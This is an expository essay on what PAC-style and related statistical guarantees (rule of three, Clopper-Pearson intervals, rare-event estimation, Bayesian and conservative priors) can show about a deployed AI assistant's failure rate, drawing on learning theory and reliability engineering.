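# What probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees promise about a deployed AI model

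## The PAC guarantee and its terms

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for working out how many random examples a learner needs before its predictions on new cases are likely to be good. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave the first version, and later received the Turing Award for it. Most of the theory concerns learning algorithms. But the form of its results is also useful to people who test AI systems, because it puts an upper limit on how often a model goes wrong and attaches a level of confidence to that limit. In full, the guarantee is one sentence:

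> With probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample S, the model h has risk at most ε on the distribution D.

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant and keeps a log of the prompts that users send. It draws 3,000 prompts from the log, independently and at random, runs the assistant once on each, and has graders check every answer for one harmful behavior. The graders find it 0 times. The company then states, with 95% confidence, that the assistant's failure rate is at most 0.1%. (If the true rate were any higher, a clean result on 3,000 prompts would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.)

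*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) makes a claim of this kind about a system that translates plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a language for modeling engineered systems. All 604 test cases ended without errors, from which the paper infers, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.5%. The paper limits this claim to cases from the mixture of prompts and four underlying models it evaluated, and excludes arbitrary inputs.

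### Loss, risk and independent draws

A *loss* is a number that scores one output. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, allow any rule for computing it that returns a nonnegative number. If the task is to predict a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements, the loss can be the squared difference between the predicted and actual weights. For a yes-or-no behavior, the loss is usually 1 when the behavior occurs and 0 when it doesn't.

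The *risk* of a model is its expected loss, which is the average loss over all the inputs D can produce, weighted by their probability. When the loss is always 0 or 1, this average equals the probability that the loss is 1, so the risk is a *failure rate*. A risk of 0.001 then means that a prompt drawn from D has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to the harmful behavior. The assistant generates its text partly at random, so the same prompt may get a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. The failure rate averages over that randomness too.

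Nobody can observe the risk directly, because that would require testing every possible input in its right proportion. The company can observe the average loss on its sample, which here is zero. The guarantee lets the company infer a limit on the risk from that average.

A failure rate depends on both the model and how it was tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues this for red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to provoke harmful outputs. The rate that testers observe depends on the model, how they elicit outputs, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. The company's 0.1% likewise depends on the assistant, the log and the graders.

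*Independent sampling* means that each member of S is a fresh draw from D, unaffected by the other draws. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and the strength of every result depends on it. Langford gives the example of rain forecasting, where a hundred consecutive days give less information than a hundred independent draws because neighboring days have similar weather. Days spaced well apart are close to independent. Chat logs have the same problem if a tester takes 3,000 prompts from one afternoon or from a handful of long conversations. A tester with a large log can avoid this by picking entries with a random number generator, which guarantees independent draws from that log. The log itself may still not resemble future traffic.

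### Two probabilities in one sentence

Both ε and δ are small numbers, and people mix them up. It helps to write the guarantee with one probability inside the other, as Kun (2014) does in *Probably Approximately Correct*:

Pr over samples S [ Pr over new inputs x ( h fails on x ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the chance that the assistant fails on one new prompt, and the *accuracy parameter* ε is the upper limit on that chance. The outer probability concerns the sample of prompts used to compute the limit. If many testers each drew their own 3,000 prompts and computed a limit by the same procedure, in the long run at most a fraction δ of them would get a false limit. This δ is the *confidence parameter*, so 95% confidence corresponds to δ = 0.05.

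If an assistant fails on exactly 0.1% of prompts, a user who sends it one prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a failure. A tester who sends it 3,000 prompts still has about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures, just by luck.

Bad luck here means an unrepresentative sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine someone learning to judge papayas on an island where 70% of them are tasty. There is always a small chance that every papaya the learner tries is bad. Kun warns that the outer probability, which δ bounds, does not range over possible distributions. D is fixed, though unknown, and only the examples drawn from it are random.

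### Valiant's definition

Valiant wanted a theory of learning as precise as the existing theory of computation. He defined learning as a machine acquiring a program that nobody wrote for it. The programs he considered recognize whether a concept applies, given a list of true-or-false facts. He called a class of these programs learnable if a single polynomial-time algorithm can learn any target program in the class. The algorithm receives random positive examples of the target, and in some versions it may also ask whether particular cases are positive. With high probability, it must output a program from the same class that almost always agrees with the target.

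Valiant's definition uses a single adjustable number, k, for both "probably" and "approximately". The algorithm must succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/k, and the program it outputs may miss at most a 1/k share of the positive examples. Valiant notes that k is used in "two independent probabilistic bounds" and that two separate numbers would be more precise. Later authors replaced k with two numbers, ε and δ.

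The algorithm also has to succeed for every distribution D. Valiant thought of D as how often each example occurs in nature, and placed no restriction on it. Suppose a learner knows that an urn contains ten types of marble, but not how common each type is. The goal is to draw a sample so that the types missing from it together make up less than 1% of the urn. By Valiant's formula, which bounds the number of draws by 2k(10 + ln k) with k = 100, about 2,900 draws are enough to succeed with probability above 99%. That number is enough whether the ten types are equally common or one type fills nearly the whole urn. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the sample misses a rare type.

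"For every distribution" means that D may be any distribution, but the examples in the sample and the inputs on which the result is judged must come from the same D. The guarantee does not cover inputs drawn from a different distribution.

### Realizable and agnostic learning

In Valiant's definition, the target belongs to the class the algorithm is learning, so a perfect answer exists and the algorithm only has to get close to it. Learning theorists call this the *realizable* case.

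Kun's example is a guessing game. One player picks an interval, draws random numbers, and labels each as inside or outside it. The other player guesses the interval from the smallest to the largest number labeled "inside". This guess never extends beyond the true interval, so all its errors fall into two gaps, one at each end. If each gap has probability at most ε/2, the total error is at most ε.

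For the gap at either end to be too big, all m examples must have missed a region of probability ε/2, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^m. Kun combines the two ends using the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance of a bad guess is therefore at most 2(1 − ε/2)^m, which drops below δ once m reaches (2/ε) ln(2/δ). For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, that is about 7,400 examples.

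The union bound doesn't require the events to be independent, which makes it handy for testers as well. If graders check the same 3,000 answers for ten behaviors, and the limit for each behavior has at most a 0.5% chance of being false, then all ten limits hold together with probability at least 95%. (The stricter confidence has a cost: with no failures of any kind, each limit is about 0.18% instead of 0.1%.)

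Realizability is a strong assumption. Two papayas of the same color and softness can taste different, and then no rule based only on color and softness is always right. *Agnostic* learning, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit to David Haussler's 1992 work, drops the assumption and no longer promises a small error. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie explain in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994) that it is called agnostic because the algorithm's designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. The algorithm's error must instead come within ε of the error of the best function in a reference class, which they call the "touchstone" class, and they point out that even the best function may make significant errors.

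In an agnostic guarantee, ε limits how much worse the learned model can be than the best model in the class. If the best model fails on 8% of inputs, a learned model that fails on 8.1% meets the guarantee with ε = 0.1%. Quoting that ε as the model's failure rate understates the rate by a factor of 81. Kearns and colleagues also gave strong evidence that agnostic learning is computationally intractable even for quite simple classes, so the guarantee may hold for an algorithm that is too slow to use. They kept the assumption that examples are independent.

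### A method that learns and a model that works

All of these definitions describe an algorithm that, given enough data, will probably find a good model, or one nearly as good as the class allows. But the company with the assistant already has a model, and wants to know that this particular model rarely fails.

That second statement needs much less theory. Langford's version takes one fixed classifier and a set of fresh examples that played no part in choosing it, and derives a limit on the classifier's error rate. The limit is valid for every distribution and every classifier, however its makers built it. It doesn't require a class of functions, realizability, or even a single correct label for each input. Langford acknowledges that, in return for this simplicity, one cannot ask within this model whether learning is possible for a given problem. A clean test of today's assistant is therefore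 not, by itself, evidence that the same training method would produce a good assistant next time.

The one firm condition is that the choice of model comes before anyone looks at the test examples. Suppose the company had instead tried 1,000 candidate assistants on the same prompts and kept one that showed no failures. The union bound would then have to cover all 1,000 candidates, and by the formula that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive for finite classes, ln(1,000/δ)/ε, the company would need about 9,900 prompts to reach the same 0.1% at the same 95%. (Theorists have also found ways to compute limits from the training data itself, which takes the same kind of correction much further.)

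Langford traces the test on fresh examples to the confidence intervals that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, fifty years before Valiant's paper. So a PAC-style guarantee about one deployed model is essentially an old statistical method described in the terms of learning theory. This is mostly good for the company, because the old method is simple and makes few assumptions. But it also means that the harder theorems about learning provide no extra support for the 0.1% figure.

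### Open questions about the 0.1%

In the company's claim, h is the assistant as configured on the day of the test, D is the distribution of prompts in the log, the loss is 1 when the graders find the behavior, ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05. With those readings, and with independent draws, the claim is correct. What anyone may conclude from it about the safety of the assistant depends on the answers to some further questions:

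1. How small a failure rate can a test of feasible size show, if 3,000 clean answers get no further than 0.1%?
2. What exactly has the 95% chance, given that the assistant's true failure rate either is or isn't below the limit?
3. Does the limit belong to this assistant or to the method that produced it, and what is left of it after an update?
4. What happens to it when the prompts that users send next month differ from the ones in the log?
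5. Could most of the failures fall on one small group of users while the overall rate stays under 0.1%?
6. If the loss measures average quality rather than this one behavior, what does a low average imply about the behavior?
7. What does a count of 0 mean if the graders overlook failures, or disagree about what a failure is?
8. Some of the theory about language models bounds their log loss, a measure of how well they predict the next word or word fragment. Does such a bound limit what the models do?
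9. How low does a failure rate have to be before it is low enough, given how many people use the assistant and how much harm one failure can do?

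## How small a failure rate testing can show

If an assistant fails on a share p of prompts, one random prompt gets a clean answer with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all get clean answers with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the smaller this probability. A tester who has seen n clean answers can therefore rule out every p that would have made such a result too unlikely. The limit ε is the point where the probability falls to δ:

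(1 − ε)^n = δ

Since (1 − ε)^n is never more than e^(−εn), a test is long enough if

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

This is the *zero-failure bound*. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so after n tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The company's 0.1% is 3 divided by 3,000.

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra prompts, because δ enters the formula only through its logarithm. Going from 95% to 99% takes about 4,600 clean prompts instead of 3,000, and 99.9% takes about 6,900. But lowering the limit on the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many prompts.

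### When the graders find a failure

The zero-failure bound no longer applies once the graders find even one harmful answer. The Clopper-Pearson interval covers any count. If x of the n answers are failures, the upper limit ε is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(n−k) = δ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n. When x = 0, the sum has a single term and the equation reduces to the zero-failure bound. For rare failures at 95% confidence, the limit is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. One harmful answer in 3,000 would raise the company's limit from 0.1% to 0.16%, and ten would raise it to 0.57%. To claim a limit of 0.1% after one failure, the company would need about 4,700 prompts.

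The company would also have to fix the number of prompts in advance. If it drew a new batch after each failure until it got through 3,000 prompts without one, it would eventually succeed unless the assistant failed on every prompt. A clean batch obtained this way is therefore no evidence of a low failure rate.

Some papers quote a two-sided interval, which also has a lower limit and splits δ between the two ends. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. With no failures, the interval's upper limit is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, so the company's clean test would give 0.12% instead of 0.1%. Both figures are valid, but a tester who only wants an upper limit can assign all of δ to that side and report 0.1%.

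Much of learning theory relies on a different tool, *Hoeffding's inequality*, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It works for any loss between 0 and 1. The probability that the risk exceeds the sample average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), so a margin of t at confidence 1 − δ needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

For a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million samples, 500 times as many as the zero-failure bound. It requires more because it has to hold whatever the true failure rate is, and sample averages fluctuate most when the rate is near one half and hardly at all when it is near zero. With 1.5 million prompts, a tester could put a limit within 0.1 percentage points of the observed rate even for an assistant that fails 30% of the time, which is more than the company needs. If the company applied the inequality to its 3,000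 clean answers, it would get a limit of 2.2%, which is correct but 22 times as high as necessary. The inequality is more useful for losses that aren't yes-or-no, such as a quality score between 0 and 1.

### From rates to counts

How much a failure rate matters depends on the number of uses, because multiplying the two gives the expected number of failures. Suppose the company's assistant has a million conversations a day, each counted as one prompt.

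| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Average number of failures the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But the company can't use its test to distinguish an assistant that never fails from one that fails a hundred times a day. The assistant handles 3,000 conversations in a little over four minutes of service, so passing the test is about as informative as running for that long without a failure.

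A stricter company might want at most a 5% chance of any failure on a given day. The failure rate would then have to be below about one in 20 million. Showing that at 95% confidence would take about 58 million tests without a failure, or nearly two months of traffic.

A company that already serves a million answers a day can easily generate 3 million for a test, but checking them is harder. A person who spends one minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Checking 3 billion answers would take 25,000 working years. An automated grader is much faster, but its mistakes affect the result.

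### The argument from reliability engineering

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors faced this problem long before chatbot developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Black-box testing, in which testers feed the software inputs and check its outputs without looking inside, would take that long on average to find one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

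Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and project the trend in the failure rate, which shortens testing of the final version. One program's failure probability per input dropped from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet a requirement of this kind after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

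Redundancy would let testers infer a much lower failure rate if separately written versions of a program failed independently. Three teams could each write a version, with the system using the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independence would mean that two failed together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing for these shared failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system, because they have to be about as rare as system failures.

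The same problem arises when an AI company adds an output filter to its assistant and multiplies the two failure rates. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts and the filter misses 0.1% of harmful answers. The product, one harmful answer per million prompts, is correct only if the filter catches the assistant's actual harmful answers as reliably as it caught the test examples. If whatever makes a prompt hard for the assistant also makes the answer hard for the filter, the real rate is higher.

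Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by estimating how likely a system is to keep running without failure. If an observer starts with no opinion about the system and sees it run for time t₀ without failure, they put the probability of a further time t without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000. Establishing even odds of a billion hours without failure requires first observing a billion such hours, or having strong evidence from elsewhere. With prompts in place of hours, the formula gives the company's assistant a 0.3% chance of getting through one day's million conversations without a failure.

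*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, makes the best-known version of this argument, about self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from the rule of three, with miles in place of prompts. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, requires about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

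Kalra and Paddock asked what test-driving could show before cars go on sale, but since then the miles have come from running a service. By September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had reported 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Waymo said its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That comparison is possible because injuries are common enough to count. For deaths, 271 million miles is about the RAND figure, which applies only if nobody died during those miles.

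Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their requirement falls from over a million years to 16 days. Language models share part of this advantage, because a company can run thousands of copies at once and needs no road or runway to test them. But an assistant with a million conversations a day receives about 12 inputs per second, slightly more than the flight-control system in their example. If the company states its target per day of service, as aircraft makers state theirs per hour of flight, each answer must be extremely reliable.

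Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. The remaining doubts concern the test setup and the method for deciding which outputs are correct. They also objected to writers who had attributed to them a fixed limit on the failure rate anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had only worked out how much failure-free operation each claim needs, and left readers to judge whether that much testing was feasible. By this reasoning, an AI company might be able to show a rate of one failure in a million, but not one in a billion, at least while people have to check the answers.

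### Estimating rates too low to observe

Black-box testing records only whether each answer was harmful. Someone with access to the model can also measure how close it came to giving a harmful answer, and several research groups have tried to estimate very low failure rates from these measurements.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods of this kind on cases where they could measure the true probability. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random prompts. The behavior they looked for was the model picking one particular token (a word or word fragment) as its next output. They ran each model on more than four billion prompts and found tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities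 with only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would nearly always produce no instances of the token and give an estimate of zero.

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the behavior more common, then corrects for the change. Each occurrence is weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the prompt's original probability and q(x) is its new one. If a prompt has become 1,000 times as common, an occurrence on that prompt has a weight of 1/1,000.

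The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, needs no example of the behavior. The tester runs ordinary prompts and records the numbers inside the network just before it produces its output. Wu and Hilton's better version splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. It then counts how many combinations would have produced the token. About 65,000 real runs can supply roughly four billion artificial ones this way.

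Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. The test conditions favored these methods, though. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and a company looking for an unseen failure has no such data. The prompts were also strings of independently drawn tokens, and each behavior was a single token. Wu and Hilton point out that the behaviors people worry about are more likely to involve long outputs or actions in the world.

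Importance sampling is correct on average over many runs. But if the search misses the prompts that cause the behavior, the estimate for that run is too low, possibly zero, and the tester can't tell from the result. Importance sampling also can't improve on the zero-failure bound unless the tester knows something about where the failures are. Probabilities add up to 1, so making some prompts more common makes others rarer. If the failures are among the rarer ones, a test with no failures is more likely to occur by luck than before. Activation extrapolation avoids the search, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that the two parts are independent. The same assumption failed for the 27 programs, though here it applies to numbers inside one network.

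*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied full-sized commercial models. The researchers measured each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the behavior being tested for. A prompt that got a clean answer may still have an elicitation probability of 1%. In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. They found that these top values tend to rise along a regular curve as the number of prompts grows. They fit the curve to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

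For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst prompt in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Their main experiment used prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these experiments, the behavior was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for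 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

These forecasts are good for quantities that a test of the same size can't observe, but they aren't limits in the PAC sense. An upper limit at 95% confidence may be too low in at most 5% of tests, whereas these forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things still to add. They also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the curve continues beyond the data. If an assistant gave harmful answers only to prompts containing a phrase that occurs once in a million prompts, a test of 3,000 would almost certainly not include the phrase. All the measured elicitation probabilities would be close to zero, and so would the forecast. The zero-failure bound would still be true,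 because one in a million is less than 0.1%. That bound can't be any lower because it has to hold for every possible assistant.

Later work has not closed this gap. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests a newer sampling method on trained language models and presents it as a diagnostic tool. The paper mentions other work that does come with guarantees, but those apply to networks with random weights and to inputs that follow a simple formula.

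### A certain lower limit for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues prove a result about large language models, but in the opposite direction. They fix one prompt, the model's settings, a maximum length, and a judge (a list of words, a classifier or a person) that labels answers as harmful. They want to know p, the probability that the model's answer to this prompt is harmful.

A language model writes one token at a time, and its software computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the exact probability of that answer. Each run produces only one answer, so the probabilities of different answers can be added. The sum for any list of harmful answers to the prompt is therefore a lower limit on p, however the list was compiled. An incomplete list gives a smaller sum, but the limit is still valid. The calculation uses no random sample,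 so the statement has no δ and is certain as long as one accepts the judge's labels.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and used a word list to judge its answers. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, they showed that at one setting p was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 1.7 million runs. Ordinary sampling on the same budget found nothing harmful and gave a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0 to 4.9%, with an upper end about 80,000 times the proven lower limit. Much of that gap comes from the small budget, since an upper end of 4.9% corresponds to only about 73 sampled answers. A few million answers would lower the upper end to around one in a million.

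A lower limit can show that a model is unsafe by a stated standard. If a company required p to be below one in ten million for this prompt, Llama at that setting would fail, however many tests it passed. But the size of the limit matters. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from their harmful examples that the model can't be certified as safe, which is right if the standard is zero. Hardly any model would meet that standard, because language models normally give every token some positive probability unless the settings cut off the unlikely ones. One of the limits they proved for another model, Microsoft's Phi-4, is about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, which is too small to matter for any number of times the prompt will ever be run.

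No lower limit can show that a model is safe, because p could be higher than the limit. At the lowest randomness setting, the method returned a limit of 0 for Phi-4, while the sampling interval allowed p to be as high as 26%. The limit also applies to a single prompt, whereas the company's claim covers all the prompts in its log. If the prompt about explosives made up one in a million of them, a p of 6 × 10⁻⁷ would add only 6 × 10⁻¹³ to the assistant's failure rate. With enough prompts and enough harmful answers, such contributions could in principle add up to more than 0.1%, which would disprove the company's claim.

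## What the confidence level refers to

The 5% in the company's claim means that if the company repeated its testing procedure on new samples, it would get a false limit at most 5% of the time. But the company ran the test only once, on one assistant with one failure rate. If that rate is 0.03%, the statement "at most 0.1%" is true, and if it is 0.12%, the statement is false. Once the test is over, whether the statement is true is no longer random, but the company doesn't know the answer.

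Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, distinguish a procedure, which gives different results on different samples, from a single interval it has produced. They illustrate this with a useless procedure that is right half the time. For a 95% version, the company could roll a twenty-sided die instead of testing the assistant. If it rolls a 1, it states that the failure rate is below zero. Otherwise, it states that the rate is at most 100%. These statements are true exactly 95% of the time, but anyone who reads one can tell whether it is true.

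Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, considered whether the true value lies within an already computed interval with the stated probability. His answer was "obviously in the negative". The belief that it does is still common. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found this misreading in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

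### The missing premise

The reasoning that leads from a clean test to "there is a 95% chance that this model is safe" goes roughly like this:

1. If the assistant failed on more than 0.1% of prompts, it would have less than a 5% chance of giving 3,000 clean answers.
2. It gave 3,000 clean answers.
3. So there is less than a 5% chance that it fails on more than 0.1% of prompts.
4. So there is at least a 95% chance that it is safe.

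Step 1 is arithmetic and step 2 is what the graders reported. Step 3 doesn't follow from them. Step 1 gives the probability of a clean test if the model is bad, and step 3 needs the probability that the model is bad if the test is clean. To get from one to the other, the company needs a further premise about how likely the assistant was to have each possible failure rate before anyone tested it. (Step 4 also assumes that a rate of 0.1% for this one behavior counts as safe.)

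Morey and colleagues recount that the statistician Arthur Bowley made this objection as soon as Neyman presented the theory. After a clean test, either the failure rate is low or something improbable has happened. Bowley argued that nobody can tell which is more likely without judging how likely a low rate was before the test.

Even if a model that misses the required failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing a test, most certificates can be false. Suppose a company tests 100 candidate models, each on its own 3,000 prompts, and certifies that a model fails on at most 0.1% of prompts if its test shows no failures. Ninety of the models fail on just over 0.1% of prompts, and each has about a 5% chance of passing. The other ten fail on 0.04%, and each has about a 30% chance. The company should expect about 4.5 passes from the ninety and 3 from the ten, so about 60% of its certificates would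 be false.

The procedure has still performed as promised. A model with one or more failures gets a limit of 0.16% or higher, and none of the 100 candidates has a true failure rate above 0.16%. So only about 4.5 of the 100 limits are false, within the 5% that δ allows. But all the false limits come from clean results, because only a clean result gives a limit as low as 0.1%.

If 90 of the candidates were good and 10 were bad, less than 2% of the certificates would be false, with the same test and the same δ. The share of false certificates also depends on how bad the bad models are, because the test is most likely to wrongly pass models that only just miss the standard. If the original 90 bad models failed on 0.2% of prompts, only about 7% of the certificates would be false, and a model that fails on 1% of prompts has practically no chance of passing.

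### Stating the premise as a prior

A Bayesian tester supplies the missing premise as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that describes the tester's beliefs before the test. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each rate x by the probability of the observed result at that rate, which is (1 − x)^n for n clean answers. The product, rescaled to add up to 1, is the *posterior*, which describes the tester's beliefs after the test.

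The usual choice for a failure rate is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1). Multiplying this by (1 − x)^n only changes an exponent, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, meaning that it treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The posterior probability that the rate is at most ε is then

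1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1)

After 3,000 clean answers, a tester with a uniform prior can say there is a 95.0% chance that the error rate is within the 0.1% limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* that a uniform prior and the classical method always give nearly the same answer here, differing by a single test.

But a uniform prior is a strange thing to believe about an AI assistant. It makes a failure rate between 60% and 70% a hundred times as likely as one below 0.1%. Other priors lead to other conclusions from the same clean test:

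| Prior | Chance that the rate is at most 0.1%, before the test | After 3,000 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 95.0% |
| Beta(½, ½), another common default | 2% | 98.6% |
| Beta(2, 998), with an average rate of 0.2% | 26% | 90.8% |
| The 100 candidates above | 10% | 40% |

The tester with the uniform prior starts with almost no confidence that the assistant meets the limit and still ends up at 95%, because nearly all of that prior's probability is on failure rates so high that the test would almost certainly have found failures. The Beta(2, 998) prior has most of its probability on rates not far above 0.1%, which are harder to rule out. So the tester has to judge both how likely the assistant is to meet the limit and how far over it the failure rate would be otherwise, and hardly anyone has evidence about the second. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a test finds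 no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on such details of the prior, and that a tester who picks a convenient formula unintentionally adds assumptions.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a response to this problem from software reliability researchers, including Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao. The tester states only beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favorable prior that is consistent with them. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, the tester needs a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal g, which is stricter than the limit ε. After a clean test, the least favorable prior puts probability θ exactly at g and all the rest just above ε. The tester's confidence in the limit is then at least

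θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^n]

For the 100 candidates, θ = 10%, g = 0.04% and ε = 0.1%, and the formula again gives 40%. The company would need about 8,600 clean answers to get from the initial 10% to 95%. If it had good reason to be 90% confident beforehand that the goal was met, about 1,200 would be enough.

RAND's figure is 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues get 69 million for someone who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for someone who is 10% confident. They suggest that the 90% could come from a simple backup safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. It is harder to see where an AI company would get comparable evidence about a language model. No number of clean tests can support a limit below g with this method, because the tester has stated no belief about rates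 that low.

In an example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), assuming a complete prior instead of only two facts about it reduces the number of tests needed by at least 34,000. The tester wants a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 inputs correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. If the tester assumes only how much probability that prior puts below two very small failure rates, and assumes the worst about everything else, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the rates chosen.

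The remaining doubt also matters because, if the limit is false, the model's failure rate could be anything above it. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out the worst case. If someone has doubt x that the failure rate is at most y, and no other information, the chance of failure on the next input could be as high as x + y − xy. With 5% doubt about a limit of 0.1%, that is 5.1%, because a model that breaks the limit might fail every time. Testing quickly rules out such extreme possibilities. In one example, an expert is initially 99% confident in a limit of 0.05%, and 50 tests without a failure lower the worst case from 1.05% to 0.057%.

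### The frequentist reply

If the company knew that 90 of its 100 candidates were bad, any statistician, including a frequentist, would use that fact. But usually nobody knows the proportions, so the prior is a matter of opinion, and two testers can report different probabilities after the same clean test. A regulator may not want to rely on the company's opinion of its own models. The classical guarantee doesn't require a prior, because a model that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of getting a clean test whatever the proportions are. In the example, the test stopped more than 85 of the 90 bad models.

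Neyman saw confidence intervals as a rule for acting. People who act as if each 95% confidence limit were true will be wrong at most 5% of the time in the long run. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) points out that Bayesian intervals generally lack this property. But Neyman's long run includes every test. If a company deploys only the models with clean tests, δ doesn't limit the share of false limits among those models.

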